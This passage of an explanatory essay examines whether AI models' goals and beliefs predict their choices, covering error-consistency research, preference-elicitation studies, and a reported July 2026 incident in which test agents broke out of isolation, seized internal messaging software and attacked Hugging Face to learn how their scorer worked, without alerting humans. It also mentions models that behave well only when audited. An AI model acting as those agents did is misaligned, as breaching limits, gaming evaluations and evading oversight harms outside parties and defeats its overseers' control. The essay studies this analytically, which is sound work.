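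When the researchers used the companies' own settings to make models reason for longer, accuracy improved and errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may be more a sign that a model has already gone wrong than the cause. That would explain both results, though nobody has tested it. Either way, when a model takes much longer than usual, a forecaster has reason to think that any failure will be hard to predict.

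Answers about disconnection varied too. On one question, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable, but it still shows that a single answer can be weak evidence of what a model would do if someone really tried to disconnect it.

### Model size, and a survey about crows and companies

Results on model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, because variance fell more slowly than squared bias, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted the consistency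 of a model's errors better than model size did.

The paper also includes an earlier survey by one of its authors (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He wanted to test the assumption that a very intelligent AI system would single-mindedly pursue one goal. He suspected instead that smarter things are more of a "hot mess". He recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis.

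In each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how little it undermined itself. A company with many projects might fit a single utility function poorly but undermine itself very little.

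Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests another explanation: crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but because crows are smarter, people understand fewer of their actions. If so, the ratings are still relevant to prediction, since an observer who can't see what a crow is trying to do can't use its goal to predict its behaviour. But the survey measured people's impressions, and impressions of crows can't show whether a language model will give the same wrong answer twice.

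### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models for which the right goal was unambiguous. They used an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly changes some numbers to lower or raise a score. It moved step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley that curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. For training data, they recorded 20,000 runs from different starting points and wrote each position and the next step as a string of digits.

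They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next step. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each trained network then had to try to descend from 4,096 starting points, beginning each step where its previous one had ended. A network that had fully learned to imitate the optimiser would end up close to the lowest point every time.

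Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and reached lower final values. As size increased, their squared bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

This demonstration is useful, but it measures variance between starting points, which is slightly different from what the other experiments measure. The networks always chose their most likely next step, so a second run from the same starting point would have gone exactly the same way. An observer with a copy of the network could therefore have predicted every error, but knowing only that it was heading for the lowest point would not have been enough.

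### Language models as dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect inconsistent failures, though they did not test either directly in their experiments. The first is that language models are dynamical systems, meaning systems whose next state depends on their present one, as with a pendulum. A language model produces each word from the text so far, and nothing in this process requires the text to move towards a goal. The second is that systems that optimise one fixed quantity are so rare among all possible dynamical systems that one picked at random has no chance of being an optimiser. Developers therefore have to train a language model both to act as an optimiser and to pursue the right goal. Hägele and colleagues think it is unclear which of these will be more robust as models grow.

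*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on LessWrong, replies that rarity proves little. Systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all dynamical systems, yet language models write it fluently because companies trained them to. Companies are also working hard to build models that can solve difficult problems over long periods. One of the researchers accepted the comparison with grammar and said the point was that any useful property takes work to train. That is reasonable, but it means the argument gives little basis for predicting how a model will behave after extensive training of this kind.

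Their other reason is that small errors accumulate unless something corrects them. Suppose every action adds an independent random error with variance *v*. After 100 actions, the total variance is 100*v*. If the system instead measures its deviation and halves it before each new action, the variance never exceeds about 1.33*v*.

This also explains why goals can predict outcomes so well. Dennett's dinner guests could have taken thousands of routes and still arrived, because a driver who misses a turning finds another way. Goals predict outcomes well when a system corrects its mistakes, but poorly when mistakes add up or can't be undone, as may happen when a model deletes the wrong file.

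### The critique and the replies

The LessWrong critique accepts that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, but disputes Hägele and colleagues' interpretation. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. Their measure covers only the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors, not how often the errors happen. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 1, even though it would rarely be wrong. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

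Another objection in the critique is that a consistent error doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the valley experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the optimiser's path, not because they had a different goal. This objection seems right, and it also applies to the faulty programs on SWE-bench.

The critique points out that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' or about equally consistent. The Gemma 3 models' errors became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions, and only slightly less consistent in the hardest group. The paper's summary nevertheless emphasised the settings in which larger models were less consistent.

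The researchers agreed with some of this. One of them replied that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. This researcher distinguished that consistency from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single run are related. The team now uses the term "error incoherence", and in the revised blog post they describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge there that the method needs tasks with a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. In the revised paper, they still report that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" and predict that advanced systems will tend to fail in ways that serve no stable goal.

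The two sides also disagree about deception. According to the critique, the paper more or less assumes that no model will behave well in tests while planning to act differently later. A member of the team answered that such a model would consistently cause an unwanted outcome, so its errors would count as bias. This is true if researchers measure the model in the situation where it misbehaves. But a model can look harmless in every test they think of, like the audited models that changed their behaviour only for Anthropic's staff.

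An inconsistent system can still do harm. A reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of Sohl-Dickstein's post, noticed that its argument seems to assume that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests treating an agent's effectiveness as its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 400 while that fraction falls from a half to a quarter, effectiveness still doubles, from 50 to 100.

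### Forecasting successes and failures

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs. An observer who assumes that it is trying to answer correctly, and is able to, will predict those runs correctly. In the other 10%, there are usually many ways for the model to go wrong, and knowing its goal doesn't help the observer predict which one will occur. Having seen earlier runs does help if the model's errors are consistent, because the observer can then expect the same mistake again.

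Even perfectly consistent errors may not help an observer predict a model's answer to a new question. A model could get a hundred questions wrong, repeating its answer to each one on every run, and those hundred answers might still have nothing in common. To predict its next answer, the observer would need a rule that connects them. For the CoinRun agents, "move right" was such a rule, since it explained their failures in levels they had never seen. Hägele and colleagues measured consistency between runs of the same question, so low error incoherence is not by itself evidence of a wrong goal.

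It is sometimes possible to predict that a model will make mistakes but not which ones. Every model in the block experiments measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger job, so a forecaster could have predicted that the models would often choose the wrong blocks. Which wrong blocks they chose depended on random errors in the readings, so that was unpredictable.

As with people, averages are easier to predict than single acts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Asking a model the same question many times and averaging its answers can therefore remove most of its inconsistent errors and make the consistent ones easier to see. This doesn't work for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because those actions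 can't be averaged.

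## Whether language models have beliefs and preferences that predict their choices

In the block experiments, the researchers told each model what to achieve and measured how well it did. Predicting a model's choice is harder when nobody has told it what to prefer. An observer then has to attribute both preferences and beliefs about its situation to the model, and check whether they predict what it does.

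### Why a dog is easier to read than a chatbot

Suppose a dog takes a sandwich from the table only when its owner is out of the room. The owner can infer that the dog expects her to stop it, because she already knows that dogs want food. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that people who study animals can usually start from an assumption about what the animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations.

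Nobody has a similar list of drives for language models. Researchers disagree about which drives, if any, to attribute to them, so an observer who sees only what a model does has to guess both its goal and its beliefs. The training objective is one candidate for the goal. Smith and colleagues compare this to the claim that every animal's goal is to pass on its genes, which may explain why dogs like food but doesn't help predict when a particular dog will take a sandwich.

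A model's beliefs also change more easily with context than an animal's or a person's. Suppose a prompt casts a model as a car salesman, and the model tells a customer that a questionable car is in good condition. The prompt may have changed what the model believes about the car, or the model may be playing a part or trying to deceive the customer, and all three would produce the same statement.

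We often settle such questions about people by watching what they do. A model that only chats produces only text, so when two of its statements conflict, we can't look to its actions to see which one it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that use software tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their words.

People can still predict what models will do surprisingly often by attributing beliefs and preferences to them. For example, a programmer may notice that Gemini "thinks" he manages his project with a different tool from the one he uses. He corrects this in the prompt and gets the right commands. But he had already told the model what to do, so he only had to infer its belief and not its goal.

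### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the same simplification to test whether beliefs predict what models do. They gave nine models decisions that depend on an unknown fact, and in most cases told them what to aim for. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects:

- Kidney disease: a short profile of a real patient from an American health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
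- Werewolf: the transcript of a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown is whether a particular player is one.
- Social science: a description of a survey experiment. The unknown is whether the average result will be higher in one group than in the other.

Each model answered sixteen questions about every case. One asked for a probability, and two asked it to pick from five levels of likelihood. The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve put four decision rules into three different forms. For example:

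- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Assume that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
- Consider a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. The other two forms have the same threshold. A system that held a steady belief and followed its instructions perfectly would therefore give the same answer to all three.

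Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, stands for the model's degree of belief in each case. They never observe *z* directly and have to estimate it from the answers. In one version of their method, the chance that the model says yes to a decision with threshold *t* follows the rule

odds of yes = (odds of *z* / odds of *t*)^*b*,

apart from a constant that allows for a general leaning towards yes or no. Suppose *z* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.2. The odds are 0.43 and 0.25, and their ratio is 1.71. If *b* is 1, the model says yes 63% of the time. If *b* is 3, it says yes 83% of the time, and as *b* grows it comes closer to always acting on its belief.

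The rule has to be this restrictive because one number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. The belief would then predict nothing, like the utility function for the twitching robot. Here a higher *z* must always make "yes" more likely, and the reported probability must equal *z* on average.

### How well the hidden number predicts

To test the method, Smolin and Wilder fitted the rules on some cases and made predictions about others. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions.

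Two scores measure how well the predictions matched the answers. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. R-squared is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on concordance and between 60% and 90% on R-squared. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions followed the estimated belief only weakly. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible rules did not noticeably improve the predictions.

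These figures are far above the 18% of variance that people's intentions explain in their later behaviour, but the comparison favours the models. A model answers closely related questions about the same written case, while people have to carry out their intentions days or weeks later, after their circumstances have changed.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the rules carry over to new forms of decision and new subjects. They fitted the rules on two of the three forms of decision and predicted the third, did the same with the three subjects, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions put almost all pairs of cases in the right order, with an R-squared of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. An observer who had learned the rules from patients and survey experiments could therefore predict a model's decision about a bet on a Werewolf player from some of its other answers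 about that player. For less capable models, these predictions were much less accurate than when the observer had already seen similar questions.

For the best models, an observer may not need all sixteen questions, because the single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. It predicted the weaker models' decisions much less well. These models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this difference, so it is not necessarily a mistake. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

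The R-squared figures measure how much better each prediction is than guessing the average answer to that question. A stricter baseline would be a prediction made directly from the patient's age and medical history, without reference to beliefs. A simple formula that added up risk factors and applied the stated threshold would also pass the test, so the experiment doesn't show that a model contains anything more than that. The results are good evidence for *as-if* beliefs, which are enough for forecasting a model's choices.

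The results support attributing goals to the models much less than they support attributing beliefs. Twelve of the thirteen decisions came with a threshold, costs or payoffs, so the model had to supply only a belief. The exception is the plain question about screening, which didn't specify a goal. If a model starts to recommend screening at a probability of 10%, it is acting as if missing a sick patient were nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. That is a preference of sorts, although the model may be repeating medical advice from its training text.

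### A kayak or an end to poverty

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what 23 models prefer when nobody gives them an aim. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". This forced choice avoids the evasive replies that chat models often give to open questions. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models give such replies because companies train them to avoid value judgements.

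Mazeika and colleagues put most questions to a model ten times and reversed the order of the options. They then fitted a model of choice in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility *m* and variance *v*, and outcome *y* has average *n* and variance *w*, then

P(choosing *x*) = Φ((*m* − *n*) / √(*v* + *w*)),

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. With averages of 1.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 each, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

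The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the fruit, compared with 25% if the choices were random. The utilities of gambles also came closer to the expected utilities of their prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent as the models get larger.

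Their most widely noticed results concern the value of human lives. According to their calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fitted the curve *a* × ln(number of lives) + *b* for each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(gap in utility / *a*).

When *a* is small, the number of lives makes little difference to the model's choices, and a slight preference can produce a high exchange rate. If the gap is 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 to one when *a* is 1 and about 12 to one when *a* is 0.2. A high rate might therefore mean that the model's choices depend too little on numbers, rather than that they depend heavily on nationality. Either would be a defect, but they lead to different predictions about what the model would do if both groups had the same number of people.

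### Reversing the options and changing the setting

When two outcomes were close in utility, models often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to answer, just as a person who doesn't care which of two identical biscuits she gets may always take the one on the left. They average the model's choices over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference. The fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

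This is a reasonable way to estimate a ranking, but it leaves out some information useful for prediction. Someone predicting GPT-4o's answer to one of these close questions would do well to guess "A", whereas the utilities would show only that the two answers were about equally likely.

The rankings were otherwise stable under superficial changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities correlated strongly when the language or option labels changed or the text contained typing errors. Putting the question after a long passage of code also made little difference. However, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* cites evidence that reversing the options or negating a statement makes models' answers less consistent.

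Meaningful context can change choices much more. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose between premium and ordinary products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised them by 36%.

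People respond to such cues in the same direction, and it is reasonable to want a better bottle of wine for a birthday. But an observer using only one ranking of the products would predict many of these choices badly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. In its experiments, models picked the funnier of two jokes, sometimes after being told in a prompt that they were professional comedians.

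Models' numerical answers can also be inconsistent with each other. If a traveller would pay £200 for one flight and £150 for another, she should be willing to pay £50 to switch from the second to the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tested whether models' answers satisfy relations like this and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The answers were about what a person wants, so they show a problem with using models to represent people, and are only indirect evidence of a problem with the models' own preferences.

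### From stated values to actions

Making a forced choice between "A" and "B" is more like answering a questionnaire than taking an action. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as collecting stated preferences. To see whether such answers predict anything else, researchers compare them with what models do in more specific situations.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with the choices they make in particular scenarios, such as which medical programme to fund. It varies details such as whether the prompt describes people as saved. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the models' stated preferences differed substantially from those revealed by their choices. The 2026 paper also cites another group's finding that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

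The gap also appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers outside the games and uses them to predict play in the final round, when no later moves can affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself. The size of the errors about the partner's money and damage to the environment varied with the game and the model.

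Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including saving the lives of people from different countries and adopting particular government policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back. This first result agrees with *Utility Engineering*.

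They then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Other language models judged which piece of work was better without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to make sure the judges could detect a difference in quality.

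| Prompt tested | Compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the prize | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize | No stated prize | 40.5% |

Offering a model something it had ranked highly did not reliably change how well it worked. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Models offered the chance to save 1,000 lives did no better than models offered no prize. The models could do better work, because they did so in response to the appeals. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices should not count as evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

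This is a serious problem for predicting a model's effort from its ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the rankings never guide action. A person who badly wants to save lives will write a better essay only if she believes the essay will save them, and the models may not have believed the sponsor's offer. The harmful prizes did affect the models' work, so the description of a prize can matter. But training against helping with harmful projects could produce that effect whether or not a model believed the offer. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most powerful models available.

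Other results suggest that models' preferences affect some actions. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted in a task for different lengths of time depending on who would receive the resulting donation. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite an earlier experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' donation recommendations and refusals matched their preferences, but those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

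Models' answers, like people's, predict an action better when the question is closer to that action. A ranking of options based on a model's forced choices predicts its other forced choices very well and seems to predict its recommendations to some extent, but so far it has been poor at predicting how hard the model will work.

### If good predictions are enough

Philosophers disagree about whether successful predictions would show that a model has beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman discuss interpretationism in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). According to their definition, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, predicts its actions well enough. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, whether a model has beliefs and desires is largely a question for experiments.

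On this view, the beliefs that Smolin and Wilder inferred are good candidates for real beliefs, at least in the strongest models and for decisions of that kind. The utilities from *Utility Engineering* easily qualify as preferences if they only have to predict further choices between "A" and "B", but not if they also have to predict how well a model writes when a preferred outcome is at stake. The definition doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be or how wide a range of actions they must cover.

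On an interpretationist view, attitudes like belief and desire depend on patterns in behaviour, and a system can have them without being conscious (Lederman and Mahowald 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). The view doesn't require any particular structure inside the system. Critics can reply that Block's lookup machine would also have beliefs by this standard if its replies fitted them well enough.

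Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions for representation in several philosophical theories, but they are more tentative about whether the models' actions are stable enough to be explained by goals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that research on internal states should start from behaviour, because the methods for matching activations to beliefs and desires are too fragile to establish on their own whether a model has them. The experiments with probes support at least part of this view, since a probe can find information in a network that the network does not use.

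Like Dennett, Smith and colleagues think there may be no further fact about exactly what someone believes. A man who has left his keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, or have no view about which, and in each case he will go home to look for it. A forecaster can predict that he will go home without knowing which of these is true, but would need to know in order to predict his answer if somebody at home offered to fetch the card and asked where to look.

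### A model, a conversation or a character

When we describe a person's beliefs and desires, we know whose they are, but the beliefs and desires of a language model might belong to at least three different things. One is the model as a whole, meaning its trained weights, which are the same in every conversation. Another is an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. The third is a persona, a character that the model can adopt in many conversations and drop in others.

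If a preference belongs to the model's weights, an observer can measure it in one conversation and expect it in all the others. But a second copy of the model may not share a preference that belongs to only one conversation.

Smolin and Wilder measured how far beliefs differ between instances. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases from each subject. For each case, the model wrote five separate passages of reasoning. The researchers then restarted the model five times from the end of each passage and asked for a probability. Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different ones, and the passage accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

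Predictions showed the same split. Answers that followed one passage helped predict decisions that followed another, which suggests that instances of one model share much of what they believe. Answers that followed the same passage as the decision usually predicted it better, sometimes much better. A forecaster can therefore usually best predict an AI system's decision by asking the copy that has been working on the problem, or at least by giving another copy the same text. Neither model was among the strongest, so the proportions may be different for those.

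In *Utility Engineering*, an experiment that Mazeika and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests that a model's preferences depend on its persona. They told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13, even though the model's weights were identical in every case. Someone who had measured Llama's preferences without mentioning a politician would have learned about the model's usual character, and could have been badly wrong about what it would choose as Trump.

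However, the usual character depends on training, so developers can change it. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated assembly of American citizens. On questions not seen in training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So the weights help determine a model's default preferences, and the prompt can replace them.

Smolin and Wilder's method could help separate the model's influence from the persona's. A researcher could measure a model's ranking of outcomes under one persona, then use it to predict the model's choices under a second persona and in a new conversation under the first. If the ranking predicted both sets of choices about equally well, the researcher could reasonably attribute the preference to the model. If it predicted choices only under the first persona, the preference would belong to that persona, and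 anyone predicting the model's choices would also have to predict which persona it would adopt.

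## Attributing goals to AI systems after real incidents

Experimenters can give a model the same choice repeatedly, but people investigating a real incident must infer the system's goal from a single chain of events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The records of this break-in are unusually good and include what the agents wrote while deciding what to do, so it is possible to ask whether the goal that investigators found afterwards would have helped anyone predict the attack.

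### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions forbid any other route. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be hacked through the specified flaw, so many agents could not complete their task within the rules.

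OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through shared internal software, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed online. Over the next three days, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face and reached private data and code. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

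### What the investigators read

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, try to establish why the agents did this. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. The investigators could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

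Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the AI readers but could not rule it out.

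The transcripts cover nearly all the agents that used the message board and none of those that didn't, which matters for any general claim about the models. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% soon joined it. A forecaster who knew only that one of these agents was on the board and that others there were attacking could have predicted that it would join, and been right nine times out of ten. Any account of the agents' motives has to be compared with that simple rule.

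### Answers, or the scorer?

The agents might have been looking for the answers to their tasks. Or they might have wanted to learn how the program that marked their work, the scorer, made its decisions, so that they could trick it. To find out, Wijk and colleagues had an AI reader tag the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
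|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two tags, since 97 had one and 89 had the other, so the tags do little to separate the two motives. When asked for each agent's main reason, the AI reader chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They also note that the two reasons overlap, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. They conclude, with suitable caution, that the attack "seemed primarily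 motivated by" understanding the scorer.

The agents' ability to produce flags before the attack is better evidence than the tags. Within hours of the first message, and more than two days before the attack, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so every agent could produce the correct flag for its own task. An agent that wanted only the flag had no reason to go on, and many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

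The motives also make different predictions about what the agents would do next:

| Motive | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Get the answer to its own task | Stops once it has the answer |
| Learn how the scorer works | Carries on after it has the answer, and leaves if Hugging Face has nothing about the scorer |
| Help the other agents | Works on shared projects even when they endanger its own result |

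Work on the attack fell off on 12 July, after the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. But a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at the same moment early that morning, and nobody knows why. The drop in activity is therefore weak evidence that the remaining agents had lost interest.

Some evidence suggests that the agents wanted to help one another. Several risked failing their own task by running experiments so that others could learn about the scorer. But many of these agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still had a chance of passing, abandoned its experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its own result was too high. Training may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher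 told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and an agent with that habit might join a project without weighing its benefits.

The other published accounts agree about the motive only in general terms. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary that Redwood published under the same title, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason, but he was one of the three investigators, so his account is not independent. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation and writes that the agents inferred Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. This explanation and the one Fortune (2026) gave in late July are closer to the search for answers. All of these accounts are compatible with the broader goal of passing the test. They differ in how narrowly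 they describe the goal, as in the example of the mouse that may want cheese or anything yellow.

"Passing the test" still describes the agent's goal better than "doing the task", because an agent trying to do the task as set would have reported that it was impossible, or given up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

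### The false belief behind the attack

The agents had concluded from reading the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by a forbidden route. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

So an observer who knew exactly what the agents wanted and how OpenAI would grade them would have predicted that they would submit their flags and stop. To predict the attack, the observer would also have had to guess that the agents would read the paper and mistake its description for OpenAI's own practice. Dennett's starting assumption, that an agent knows the truths that matter to it, therefore gives the wrong prediction here.

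The goal of passing by any means also predicts some actions that the agents refused to take. One agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and asked the others about emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, which was probably also taking part in the attack, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan.

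Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, but this seldom made much difference to what they did. One continued the attack because "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### Explaining an attack and predicting one

One of the investigators wrote a personal essay about the incident, titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all become useful ways to do that. This explanation is plausible, but it would have fitted just as well if the agents had attacked a different company or had never left OpenAI's network.

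A goal can be almost certain to explain an incident after the fact and still be a poor way to predict one. Suppose that 20,000 out of 100,000 agents will cheat when they get stuck, and that 5% of these cheats will attack an outside company. Of the other 80,000 agents, only one in 10,000 will do so. That makes 1,000 attacks by cheats and 8 by the rest. After an attack, an investigator can be 99% sure that the agent responsible was a cheat. But someone who knew beforehand that an agent was a cheat should have given it only a 5% chance of attacking a company.

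The agents' past behaviour would have been a better basis for a forecast than a theory of their motives. According to OpenAI, an agent in training on 8 May could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to get round the restrictions on its internet access. Within a week, other agents were leaving one another notes asking for missing files, and one had searched Hugging Face with an exposed login. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the internal software they were using to communicate. OpenAI closed off the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the next day agents found a new way to exchange messages.

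A forecaster could have predicted from this record that agents with impossible tasks would look for a way out and help one another find it. That prediction would have been right, and it required no knowledge of the scorer. The same rule also covers the spreadsheet, which has nothing to do with how ExploitGym is scored. The rule would not have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face in the second week of July. It also looks more obvious now than it could have in June, because OpenAI compiled the list of warnings after the attack, and nobody has published a matching list of odd incidents that led to nothing.

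### Ten runs out of 122

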